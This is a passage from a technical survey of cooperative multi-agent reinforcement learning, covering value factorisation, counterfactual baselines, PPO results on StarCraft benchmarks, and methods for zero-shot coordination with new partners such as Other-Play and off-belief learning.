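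$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f_s(Q_1,Q_2), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_1} \ge 0, \quad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_2} \ge 0.$$

The function $f_s$ can be nonlinear and depend on the full state $s$, but raising either player's value must never lower the total. QMIX enforces this by using only non-negative weights in the mixing network that computes $f_s$. Another network computes these weights from the state. The players don't need the mixing network after training. In the two-step game, QMIX learned the table's values accurately and obtained a payoff of 8.

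Both methods satisfy a condition called *individual-global-max*:

$$\arg\max_{a_1,a_2} Q_{\text{tot}} = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1,\; \arg\max_{a_2} Q_2\Big).$$

Under this condition, each player's own best action is part of the best joint action, so the players' separate choices maximise $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The condition does not guarantee that $Q_{\text{tot}}$ accurately estimates the team's value.

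QMIX still fails on the table with the −12 penalty. Player 1 should choose the first action if player 2 does, and another action otherwise. But QMIX's mixing function never decreases, so QMIX must rank player 1's actions in the same order whatever player 2 does. Its closest fit assigns about −8 to all five cells in the first row and column, since their payoffs average −8, and about 0 to the rest.

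QTRAN relaxes this restriction. It learns a joint value $Q$ of any shape and separate values $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ alongside it. If $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_2$ are the actions with the highest separate values, and both players see the full state, training aims for

$$Q_1(\bar a_1)+Q_2(\bar a_2) = Q(\bar a_1,\bar a_2), \qquad Q_1(a_1)+Q_2(a_2) \ge Q(a_1,a_2) \text{ elsewhere.}$$

The sum has to equal the true value only at the joint action the players will choose. It may be too high anywhere else, as long as it stays below the sum at that joint action. The true value of any other joint action is then at most its sum, which is at most $Q(\bar a_1,\bar a_2)$, so no other joint action can be better.

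Son and colleagues trained all three methods on the penalty table for 20,000 steps of random play:

| Method | Estimate for the best cell | Highest estimate elsewhere | Reward for the chosen cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | −5.42 | −3.02 | 0 |
| QMIX | −8.08 | 0.03 | 0 |
| QTRAN, sum of separate values | 8.00 | 6.13 | 8 |

The same pattern appeared in a hunting game, where a team gets a reward of 1 if at least two predators catch the prey together and a penalty if one catches it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey.

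However, QTRAN's conditions cover every joint action, and enforcing them exactly takes too much computation in a large game. QTRAN instead penalises violations, but Rashid and colleagues found these penalties difficult to optimise. In their StarCraft tests, QTRAN barely beat independent Q-learning on fairly easy tasks, so a method may fail to learn the right answer even when it can represent it.

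### Asking what one player changed

*Actor-critic* methods train a policy directly. The *actor* is the policy network, and the *critic* is a second network that estimates values during training. After each action, the program computes the *advantage*, which is the result minus a baseline. It raises the action's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

With a shared reward, a player's advantage can depend mostly on what the partner did. Suppose player 1 adds 1 to the reward by working and player 2 adds 10, and each works half the time. The average reward is 5.5. If only player 2 works, the team gets 10, 4.5 above average. A program that uses the average as the baseline for both players will then make player 1 more likely to idle.

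*Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients*, or COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, gives each player a separate baseline. For player 1, the advantage is

$$A_1 = Q(s,a_1,a_2) - \sum_{a_1'} \pi_1(a_1' \mid h_1)\, Q(s,a_1',a_2).$$

The critic $Q$ takes the full state and both actions as input. The second term is the team's expected value if player 1 chose again while player 2's action stayed the same. In the example, player 1's baseline is 10.5, so idling has an advantage of −0.5. Player 2's baseline is 5, so working has an advantage of 5.

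COMA's critic takes the partner's action as an input and outputs one value for each of the player's own actions, instead of one for each joint action. A single pass through the network therefore gives every value in the formula.

COMA builds on *difference rewards*, which compare the shared reward with what the team would have received if one player had taken a default action. Difference rewards usually require a simulator to calculate the alternative and someone to choose the default action. COMA instead estimates the alternative with its critic, averaging over the actions in the player's current policy rather than using a default.

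The counterfactual baseline makes learning less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. In the example with the shared baseline, player 1's advantage for being idle is 4.5 when player 2 works and −5.5 when player 2 doesn't, which averages to the same −0.5. COMA therefore doesn't solve the miscoordination problem. If both players start by choosing actions uniformly at random in the −12 table, the first action has an average advantage of −0.89, and training moves them away from it. Foerster and colleagues prove only that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy.

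### Separate learners return

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is a standard actor-critic method for one player that limits how far the policy moves in each round of training. If $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and $A$ is its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" moves $\rho$ to the nearest end of the range if it falls outside. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the program gains nothing by raising a good action's probability from 0.5 to more than 0.6 in one round.

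Independent PPO (IPPO) applies PPO to each player, with a critic that receives only that player's observations. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) also gives the critic information about the full state. Both methods train every player on the team reward without trying to separate the players' contributions, so the partner's effect has to average out over many games. Their "independent" learners usually share one set of network parameters, which makes them less separate than the learners in the earlier section, which learned only from their own experience.

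Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, suggest that clipping helps because it limits sudden changes in each player's policy that would disrupt the other players' learning. When they removed clipping from both the policy and the critic, IPPO did poorly on all six maps they tried. Lowering the learning rate instead did not restore its performance.

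### The StarCraft comparisons

Researchers have compared these methods mainly on the *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC), which Rashid and colleagues built from battles in StarCraft II. A separate player controls each unit on one side and sees only that unit's surroundings. The enemy is controlled by the game's built-in program, which doesn't learn. The enemy is therefore part of the environment, and the learning side plays a common-payoff game with up to 27 players.

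Rashid and colleagues did five training runs on each of 14 maps. QMIX had the highest win rate overall, and QMIX, VDN and independent Q-learning all did much better than COMA. They took the gap with COMA as evidence that value-based methods learn from less data than policy-gradient methods, since value-based methods, unlike most policy-gradient methods, can reuse old experience.

Within a year, PPO had weakened that explanation. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO beat QMIX on three difficult maps, although it used no information about the full state. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, then compared the methods on 23 maps, with up to 10 million steps per run and equally large searches for good settings. MAPPO matched or beat QMIX on every map. Most of the differences were a few percentage points, but some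 of the harder maps showed larger ones. These are median win rates over six runs, in per cent:

| Battle | QMIX | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines against 6 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 39.1 | 69.5 | 93.8 |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings ("corridor") | 84.4 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 9.4 | 84.4 | 88.3 |

The information in MAPPO's critic made little difference on most maps but helped in the largest battle. Hanabi shows a similar pattern. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points, MAPPO 23.89 and VDN 23.83. With five, MAPPO averaged 23.04, VDN 21.28 and IPPO 20.75. These results undermined the assumption that a team needs a factorised value or an explicit division of credit, and PPO became a standard baseline.

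Reported scores for the same algorithm can differ widely. On the corridor map, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite an early MAPPO result of 0%, whereas Yu and colleagues report 100%. Yu and colleagues trace PPO's performance to five details of its implementation and settings, including what information the critic receives. A gap between two methods in one comparison may therefore reflect how carefully researchers tuned each one.

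The results also depend on SMAC itself, whose battles apparently contain little of the miscoordination that makes VDN and QMIX fail in the −12 table. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a battle gives units many chances to adjust to each other, so they rarely have to switch actions at the same moment. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that SMAC's payoffs nearly satisfy QMIX's restriction, and the less restricted method it proposes gained little over QMIX on a difficult map. IPPO's success on SMAC therefore doesn't show that separate learners can solve the climbing game.

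### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Each SMAC map begins with the same units in the same places. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a game has a fixed start and no randomness, the players can follow a memorised sequence of actions and ignore what they see. SMAC has some randomness, but policies that make little use of their observations can still solve part of it. Its successor, SMACv2 (2023), varies the units and their starting positions from battle to battle, so the players have to respond to what they observe.

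In 2026, win rates were still clearly lower on the SMACv2 maps than on the older SMAC maps. *MAGIC* (2026) reports win rates between 83% and 98% for its new method on five SMAC maps. In SMACv2 battles with five Protoss units on each side, the same method won 66.5%, MAPPO 47.5% and QMIX 36.8%. *MASTARS* (November 2026) used QMIX to generate example SMACv2 battles, and the win rate in these was also well below 100%.

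*MAGIC* also shows how much baseline results still vary between experiments. Its MAPPO won 54.8% of games on the corridor map, compared with 100% in the earlier experiments, and its QMIX won 58.6% with the six Hydralisks, up from 9.4%. Both differences are larger than the gap between *MAGIC*'s new method and MAPPO on the SMACv2 map.

Another difficulty is that the players train on a reward that differs from the win rate. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual SMAC reward, which combines the damage dealt to enemies with 10 points per kill and 200 for a win. A team can therefore increase its reward without winning more often. In the SMACv2 tests of *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the new method received slightly more reward than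 QMIX but won about as often. The paper argues that reward is the fairer measure of a learning algorithm because the algorithm maximises reward, but for someone who wants to win battles, the mismatch is a fault in the reward.

### Whether the reward is really common

SMAC and the football scenarios that Yu and colleagues used are both common-payoff games. SMAC gives every unit the same reward, including units that did no damage. In the football scenarios, each player's actions generate separate points, but the program adds these up and gives every player the total.

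VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and COMA all assume a shared reward. IPPO does not, because each learner only needs some reward to maximise. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) defines the method with an individual reward for each player. The use of IPPO therefore does not show that the players share an objective. If football players were each rewarded only for their own points, IPPO would be training them in a general-sum game, where a player might shoot when passing would be better for the team.

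Difference rewards are an intermediate case. Each player receives the shared reward minus an amount that can differ between players but doesn't depend on that player's own action. Garrido-Merchán proves that, in a one-round game, the original shared reward remains a potential function and the deterministic equilibria stay the same. Difference rewards don't have to add up to the team's reward. If two players earn 10 together and nothing alone, each has a difference reward of 10, for a total of 20. The *Shapley value*, which averages a player's contribution over every order in which the players could join, gives each of them 5. It takes more computation, because the number of possible groups doubles with each additional player.

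### Teams of language models

Two language models can also learn from a shared reward. For example, one might write a program and the other revise it, with both receiving 1 if the final version passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. This is a common-payoff game with alternating turns, in which each model's action is the text it writes. Policy-gradient methods apply almost unchanged.

The simplest way to assign credit is to let the pair attempt the same task several times and compare each result with the average. If two of four attempts pass, both models get an advantage of 0.5 for each passing attempt and −0.5 for each failure. But if the writer produced a correct program and the reviser broke it, the writer still gets −0.5.

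A counterfactual comparison like COMA's can separate the draft's contribution from the revision's. The training program keeps one draft fixed and samples several revisions of it. If three out of four pass, each passing revision has an advantage of 0.25 and the failing one has −0.75. The draft scores 0.75, which the training program compares with the average for other drafts. The drawback is that four drafts with four revisions each require 16 revisions instead of four.

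A fair comparison with a single model has to account for the team's extra computing. If one model passes the tests 60% of the time, at least one of two independent attempts will pass 84% of the time. If the tests can be used to select the better attempt, a team that uses as much computing as two attempts has to beat 84%. The single model also needs as much training as the pair received in total, and a chance to revise its own drafts. Otherwise, the additional training or the revision could explain the team's apparent advantage.

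## Why cooperative agents fail with partners they did not train with

A zero-sum equilibrium policy keeps its minimax guarantee against opponents it did not train against, but a policy for a common-payoff game has no such guarantee with new partners. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small game trees. In each, an AI moves left or right, then a human moves left or right, and the game ends.

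In the competitive tree, the AI tries to maximize the payoff and the human tries to minimize it. The AI goes right, expecting the human to pick an outcome worth 3, but the human mistakenly picks the other outcome and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both try to maximize the payoff. The AI goes left, expecting the human to pick an outcome worth 8, but the human again makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

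The same holds in larger games. Suppose the AI computes an optimal plan $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ for both players and follows its own half, while the human uses some other policy $\pi_2$. In a zero-sum game, the value of the plan is the least the AI can get on average. In a common-payoff game, it is the most:

$$u(\pi_1^*,\pi_2) \le u(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*).$$

### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. Both cooks see everything, and a test game lasts 400 steps. The five kitchens pose different problems:

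- In *Cramped Room*, the cooks easily get in each other's way.
- In *Asymmetric Advantages*, each cook is better placed for a different job.
- In *Coordination Ring*, they share a loop and collide if they go round it in opposite directions.
- In *Forced Coordination*, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.
- In *Counter Circuit*, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them round it.

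The researchers recorded pairs of people playing each kitchen and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen. They split these games into two sets and trained a network on each to imitate the players, a technique called *behaviour cloning*. One network served as a training partner and the other as the human in tests, so no agent could do well just by memorising its training partner.

They then compared several agents, including the imitation network itself. One learned by self-play, and another came from a population of three agents that trained with each other. A third trained with the first human model, and in most kitchens it began with a period of self-play.

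The self-play and population agents scored very well with their training partners, but with the simulated human they struggled to match even the imitation network. The agent trained with a human model did much better. Some of the drop was unavoidable because the simulated human was a weaker cook than a trained agent. To allow for this, the researchers also trained an agent with the simulated human itself, and the self-play agents fell well short of that agent too.

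Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01) after the researchers removed 41 games. They removed some because the person did nothing or the game was cut short, and others because the person seemed to be uncooperative, either testing the agent or blocking its way on purpose. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), but the advantage over the population agent remained significant.

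Carroll and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker with real people because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept taking one route to the serving counter even when someone was standing in it. People learned to keep out of its way, but the simulated human could not learn during a game. The human model also imitated people poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so training with it helped less there.

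### Measuring the gap

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually test agents in cross-play, with partners from separate training runs. Their goal is *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating well with an independently trained partner at the first meeting. Suppose $n$ runs of the same program differ only in their random seed, the number that determines their random choices, and run $i$ produces the policies $\pi_1^i$ and $\pi_2^i$. The average self-play and cross-play scores are

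$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u(\pi_1^i,\pi_2^i), \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} u(\pi_1^i,\pi_2^j),$$

and the gap is $\text{SP} - \text{XP}$.

For example, suppose that of four runs in the side-of-the-road game, two settle on left and two on right. Every run scores 1 with its own partner. 4 of the 12 cross-pairings match, so the cross-play score is 1/3 and the gap is 2/3. In a zero-sum game, there would be no gap if every run had reached an equilibrium, because the equilibria are interchangeable.

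The gap between an agent's scores with its training partner and with new partners can be larger than the whole self-play score. *OvercookedV2*, the benchmark of Gessler and colleagues, adds several ingredients and a recipe that not every cook can see. They trained ten pairs by plain self-play in each of its kitchens. In a kitchen called Demo Cook Simple, agents averaged 172 points with their training partner and 36 with partners from other runs. In Test Time Simple, they averaged 145 and −81. The agents had learned private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter to indicate the recipe. Partners from other runs had not learned the same signals, and the pairs either stalled or kept serving the wrong dish. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, nearly closed both gaps with a method that the next section covers.

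### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar states

The usual explanation for the gap is that agents trained in separate runs learn incompatible conventions. In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents usually expected players to move in one direction around the ring, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues also mention agents for the card game Hanabi that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

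The other explanation is that self-play agents have too little experience of the states a new partner creates. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that self-play in a zero-sum game keeps producing new situations, because each copy gains by finding something the other handles badly. (Attacks on Go programs showed that it still misses some.) Once a cooperative pair has a routine that works, neither player gains by deviating from it unilaterally, so the pair stops seeing new situations.

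Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had published. They found that if a person left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or repeatedly put down and pick up the same onion. The agent could make soup, but apparently not when the kitchen was in that state.

A small game shows that unfamiliar states alone can make agents do worse with new partners. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which of them lights up. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can always be right by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need a convention. Yet agents from ten self-play pairs did well only with their own partners, because each Bob had learned about only the few bulbs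 that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

In the coin game from the section on hidden information, by contrast, practice with both bits won't help two players who have learned opposite codes, because the receiver can't tell from the message which code the sender is using.

### Evidence on the cause

To separate the explanations in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues changed where training games started. They paired agents from all ten runs, saved every tenth state from their games, and continued ordinary self-play from randomly chosen saved states, repeating this process ten times during training. The agents practised in states that other partners had created, but never trained with those partners. The table compares the results with standard self-play in the five original kitchens and three from OvercookedV2.

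| Kitchen | Standard: own partner | Standard: other runs | Extra states: own partner | Extra states: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |
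| Test Time Simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap in the original game comes largely from poor coverage of states, and that the game is therefore unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. The result for Forced Coordination strongly supports this, since the gap almost disappears. The evidence is weaker in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where agents still lose about a quarter of their score with a new partner. The extra states may also have made agents from different runs behave more alike, even though they never trained together, because all ten runs drew on the same pool of states.

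The size of the original gap is uncertain. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) repeated standard self-play with ten seeds and found scores of 253 and 187 in Cramped Room, a gap of 66, compared with the 2 that Gessler and colleagues found. The gaps in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit were also larger, at 246 and 126. Gessler and colleagues attribute their small gap in Cramped Room to the few good strategies available there, but both experiments used the same kitchen, so details of the training must matter too.

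In OvercookedV2, extra states helped much less. They raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 in Demo Cook Simple, where the ingredient that the informed cook puts in the pot is evidence of the recipe. An agent can learn to interpret this evidence from wider experience, like Bob with the bulbs. In Test Time Simple, no signal has a fixed meaning. The cooks could work out a code during the game, because they can see when a delivery succeeds. But agents trained by self-play start with a code already fixed, and their cross-play score stayed far below zero.

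Conventions can clash even when both players see everything. Jha and colleagues designed a game in which two players start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. One training run might learn that the red player goes up and the blue player goes down, and another the reverse, so players from different runs head for the same square. The game is long enough for either player to turn round and still do well, but they fail to recover from the clash because they lack experience with it. A pair in self-play never heads for the same square once it has learned the game. Incompatible conventions and inexperience are therefore hard to separate as explanations for failure in a game like this one.

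Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens. Jha and colleagues tested a similar idea by varying the starting positions and goals in the grid game, and their self-play agents then coordinated with new partners almost perfectly. This fits the coverage explanation, since each agent still trained only with itself. However, the variation also makes a fixed rule like "red goes up" less useful, so it may have removed the conventions as well.

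Varied training doesn't always remove these habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which two players must meet at the same one of two goals, like the friends choosing between the park and the station. Agents trained by self-play on many arrangements handled new arrangements well with a familiar partner, but did clearly worse with a new one. The researchers also compared agents from separate runs in Counter Circuit, after all of them had trained on many other kitchens. When holding an onion just below a pot, agents from some runs preferred to walk left, while agents from others preferred to move up to the pot. This is direct evidence of different habits in the original Overcooked, although different habits lower the score only if they conflict.

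Carroll and colleagues report another result that neither explanation accounts for. In two kitchens, they tested a program that calculated a near-optimal plan for both cooks and recalculated it after every step. The program could plan from any state, so no state was unfamiliar to it, but it still did far worse with the simulated human than with a copy of itself. Much of the drop seemed to come from planning for a partner who moved optimally, when the simulated human was much slower. This is the same mistake as in the cooperative game tree, and an agent could make it even if both players had the same conventions and plenty of experience.

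A fall in score after a change of partner therefore doesn't show what caused it. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure conventions without changing partners. Whenever a Hanabi player plays a card, they calculate the probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If plays fail much less often than this predicts, the players are probably inferring more from the hints than their literal content. In 425 games between people on a public website, the failure rate was 26 percentage points lower than predicted.

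The method also identifies particular conventions. People sometimes play a card that no hint has touched, immediately after a colour hint about a different card. If the hint carried only its literal meaning, such plays would fail 70% of the time, but they failed 6% of the time. The website's community teaches this convention, while the agents in the study hardly ever made such plays. The measure is imperfect because a partner who chooses to give hints about playable cards also lowers the failure rate.

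### Success beside people in Dota and Capture the Flag

Two well-known systems seem to contradict this. One is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019. It had trained with copies of itself controlling every character on its team. When OpenAI let people take over some of the characters, it was surprised that the program could play alongside them. Testers reported feeling supported by their AI teammates, but OpenAI gave no measure of teamwork, so the evidence is mainly these impressions.

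In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a game in which two teams try to carry off each other's flags. In a tournament with 40 people, a team of two agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than a team of two people. People beat a team of two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. DeepMind (2019) reported that surveyed participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

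Carroll and colleagues object that the advantage in both games may come from the AI's individual ability rather than from coordination. The agents in Capture the Flag hit 80% of their shots, compared with 48% for people, and reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds instead of 559. They still won more often than people after the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level, so aim was only part of their advantage. Two evenly matched pairs of agents would each win half of their decided games, so replacing one agent with a person removed most of the team's chance of winning. But the 5% figure is little evidence about teamwork, because the person could have been a weaker player, the two could have coordinated badly, or both.

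The Capture the Flag training also went beyond plain self-play. Each of 30 agents learned with teammates and opponents drawn from the whole population, on maps that changed from game to game. This exposes agents to many more states and to partners with different habits, so the result doesn't show that an agent trained only with itself would do as well.

### Whether random seeds make a fair test

Agents in cross-play usually share the same code, network design and training settings. Two companies that built agents independently would make different choices, so a cross-play score might overestimate how well their agents would cooperate.

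In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in the cooperative card game Yokai for one training method, Other-Play, which the next section explains. They made 22 versions of the program by varying details such as the network type, the initial parameters and the discount factor, trained each version with eight seeds, and discarded 11 versions that played poorly even with their own partners. Among the rest, the average cross-play score was 4.89 (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) between runs of the same version and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) between runs of different versions. The intervals overlap, so changing these details made no detectable difference.

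This is reassuring, but it covers only one method in one game. The same team wrote all the versions using the same basic learning algorithm, so they probably differ less than programs by strangers who had only read a description of the method. Wolski and colleagues also cite earlier work in which two training settings noticeably changed the cross-play scores of ordinary PPO agents. Other-Play discourages arbitrary conventions, so it may be less sensitive to such details than plain self-play.

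The number of runs also matters. Ten runs give 90 cross-pairings, but a single bad run appears in 18 of them, so the pairings are far from 90 independent tests. In one of the Yokai versions, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker. Wolski and colleagues therefore used each run in only one pairing per version when calculating their confidence intervals.

Agreement between runs also does not guarantee agreement with people. Chirra and colleagues call a high cross-play score necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination. In their two-player Hanabi results, ordinary PPO agents averaged 15.63 points out of 25 with partners from other runs and 13.60 with bots trained on games between people. Adding a large bonus for random play during training raised the score with partners from other runs to 24.43, almost as high as in self-play, but the score with the bots fell to 11.64. The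 runs had learned to play in compatible ways, but the bots trained on human games played differently.

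## Methods for cooperating with new partners

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) turned zero-shot coordination into the problem of choosing one learning algorithm for all designers to use. Its example is several firms building self-driving cars that will meet on the road. The firms can't train their cars together, but they can agree on how each firm will train its own. Each designer runs the algorithm separately, gets a policy for each player, and keeps one of them. The algorithm is good if policies from different designers score well together.

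The designers may agree on an algorithm, but not on names for the states, actions and observations. If they shared names, they could agree on a convention such as driving on the left. The algorithm has to find a compatible way to play using only the structure of the game, meaning which actions lead to which states and rewards.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and if they pull the same lever, both receive its payoff. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. An agent trained to respond to such partners does no better, because the partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. Both players could earn 0.9 by pulling the tenth lever.

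*Other-Play* is a version of self-play in which the partner's policy is randomly relabelled. Let $\phi$ be a symmetry of the game, which means a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves all rewards and probabilities unchanged. Other-Play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[u(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

with every symmetry equally likely. In practice, the program gives each player their own random relabelling at the start of each training game.

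In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine levers that pay 1. If the players pull the odd lever with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the objective is

$$0.9\,q_1q_2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-q_1)(1-q_2).$$

It doesn't matter how the players divide the remaining probability among the nine levers, because after a random shuffle, two players who each pull one of the nine match only one time in nine. The maximum average payoff is 0.9, which the players get by always pulling the odd lever. That lever would remain the best choice at any payoff above 1/9. If all ten levers paid 1, the best possible average would be 0.1, so the players do better when one lever pays less than the others.

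Other-Play can't help when nothing distinguishes the options. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes letting each agent see what its partner is attending to, so they can settle on the same card during the game.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the permutations of the five card colours as symmetries. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of their basic training algorithm from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25. When they also trained the agents to predict which of their own cards were playable, the average was 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. All four versions scored about 24 with the partners they had trained with.

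Shuffling the colours prevents a convention such as "red means play the newest card", but not one that treats all colours alike. In one Other-Play run, a hint of any colour meant that the partner should play their fifth card. Other-Play also requires someone to specify the symmetries, which is easy for card colours but may be difficult in a less regular environment.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a more basic problem, which is that two players can each follow a plan that maximises the Other-Play objective and still fail to coordinate. In their example, two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds, earning 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. Since the levers are interchangeable, the players have to choose at random in the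 first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan earns 0.5 on average when both players follow it, and both plans maximise the Other-Play objective. But a player who repeats and a player who switches earn −0.5 on average, because they always mismatch in the second round after matching in the first. In the experiments, training runs produced the two plans about equally often.

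Treutlein and colleagues fixed this with a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the one that a shared random neural network scores highest. They proved that a suitable rule of this kind is optimal for their formal version of the designers' problem, but they consider the solution unsatisfactory. Designers who share an arbitrary network have agreed on a convention in advance, which the ban on names was meant to prevent. Treutlein and colleagues suggest allowing designers to share only high-level ideas, and not code, parameters or random seeds. "Repeat what worked" might count as a high-level idea, although the researchers admit that the line between the two categories is vague.

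### Controlling what past actions mean

In *off-belief learning*, an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, while expecting both players to follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, define the value of a player's history $h_i$ as

$$V^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(h_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\tau\mid h_i,\pi_0)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\big],$$

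where $\tau$ is the full history of the game, including what player $i$ has not seen. If $\pi_0$ is random, a partner's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond the hint's literal content. A green card is green, but the agent doesn't infer that it is playable.

A guessing game shows why it helps to make different assumptions about the past and the future. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both players receive 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Bob can instead quit, for a payoff of 0.5. Alice can signal with a lamp without reducing the payoff, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces the payoff by 5, or quit, for a payoff of 1.

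- *Self-play* learns a lamp code worth 10. With a partner who learned the opposite code, the pair gets −10.
- *A best response to a random partner* has Alice quit, because a random Bob would waste the information even if he saw the animal.
- *Off-belief learning* has Bob treat the lamp as meaningless and quit for 0.5 if he sees nothing else. But Alice expects Bob to use whatever he can see, so she removes the barrier and they earn 5.

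Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure has a unique result for a given $\pi_0$, provided that players take turns and choose better actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the best one. Separate runs should therefore agree. The proof fails when players move simultaneously, and off-belief learning could then settle on either side of the road. A designer can impose an artificial order of moves that the players don't see, but then the second driver assumes that the first chose at random, and both end up choosing a side at random.

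An agent that ignores everything implicit in its partner's behaviour wastes information. The method therefore repeats the procedure, using the policy from each level as the $\pi_0$ of the next. At level 2, an agent assumes that its partner has been giving useful hints. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column shows scores with "Clone Bot", a network trained to imitate human play in games from an online platform.

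| Method | Own partner | Other runs | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

At level 1, a pair can score almost 21 points with practically no conventions. Later levels regain nearly all the points that conventions provide, and agents from separate runs remain compatible. The method requires a series of training runs, each of which needs a model of hidden cards and a simulator that can restart from imagined states. Small errors also build up, and in the guessing game separate runs began to diverge at higher levels even though the theoretical answer is unique.

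### Discouraging arbitrary choices

A simpler method changes one number in ordinary self-play. Many training programs add a bonus of $\alpha$ times the *entropy* of a player's action probabilities,

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a),$$

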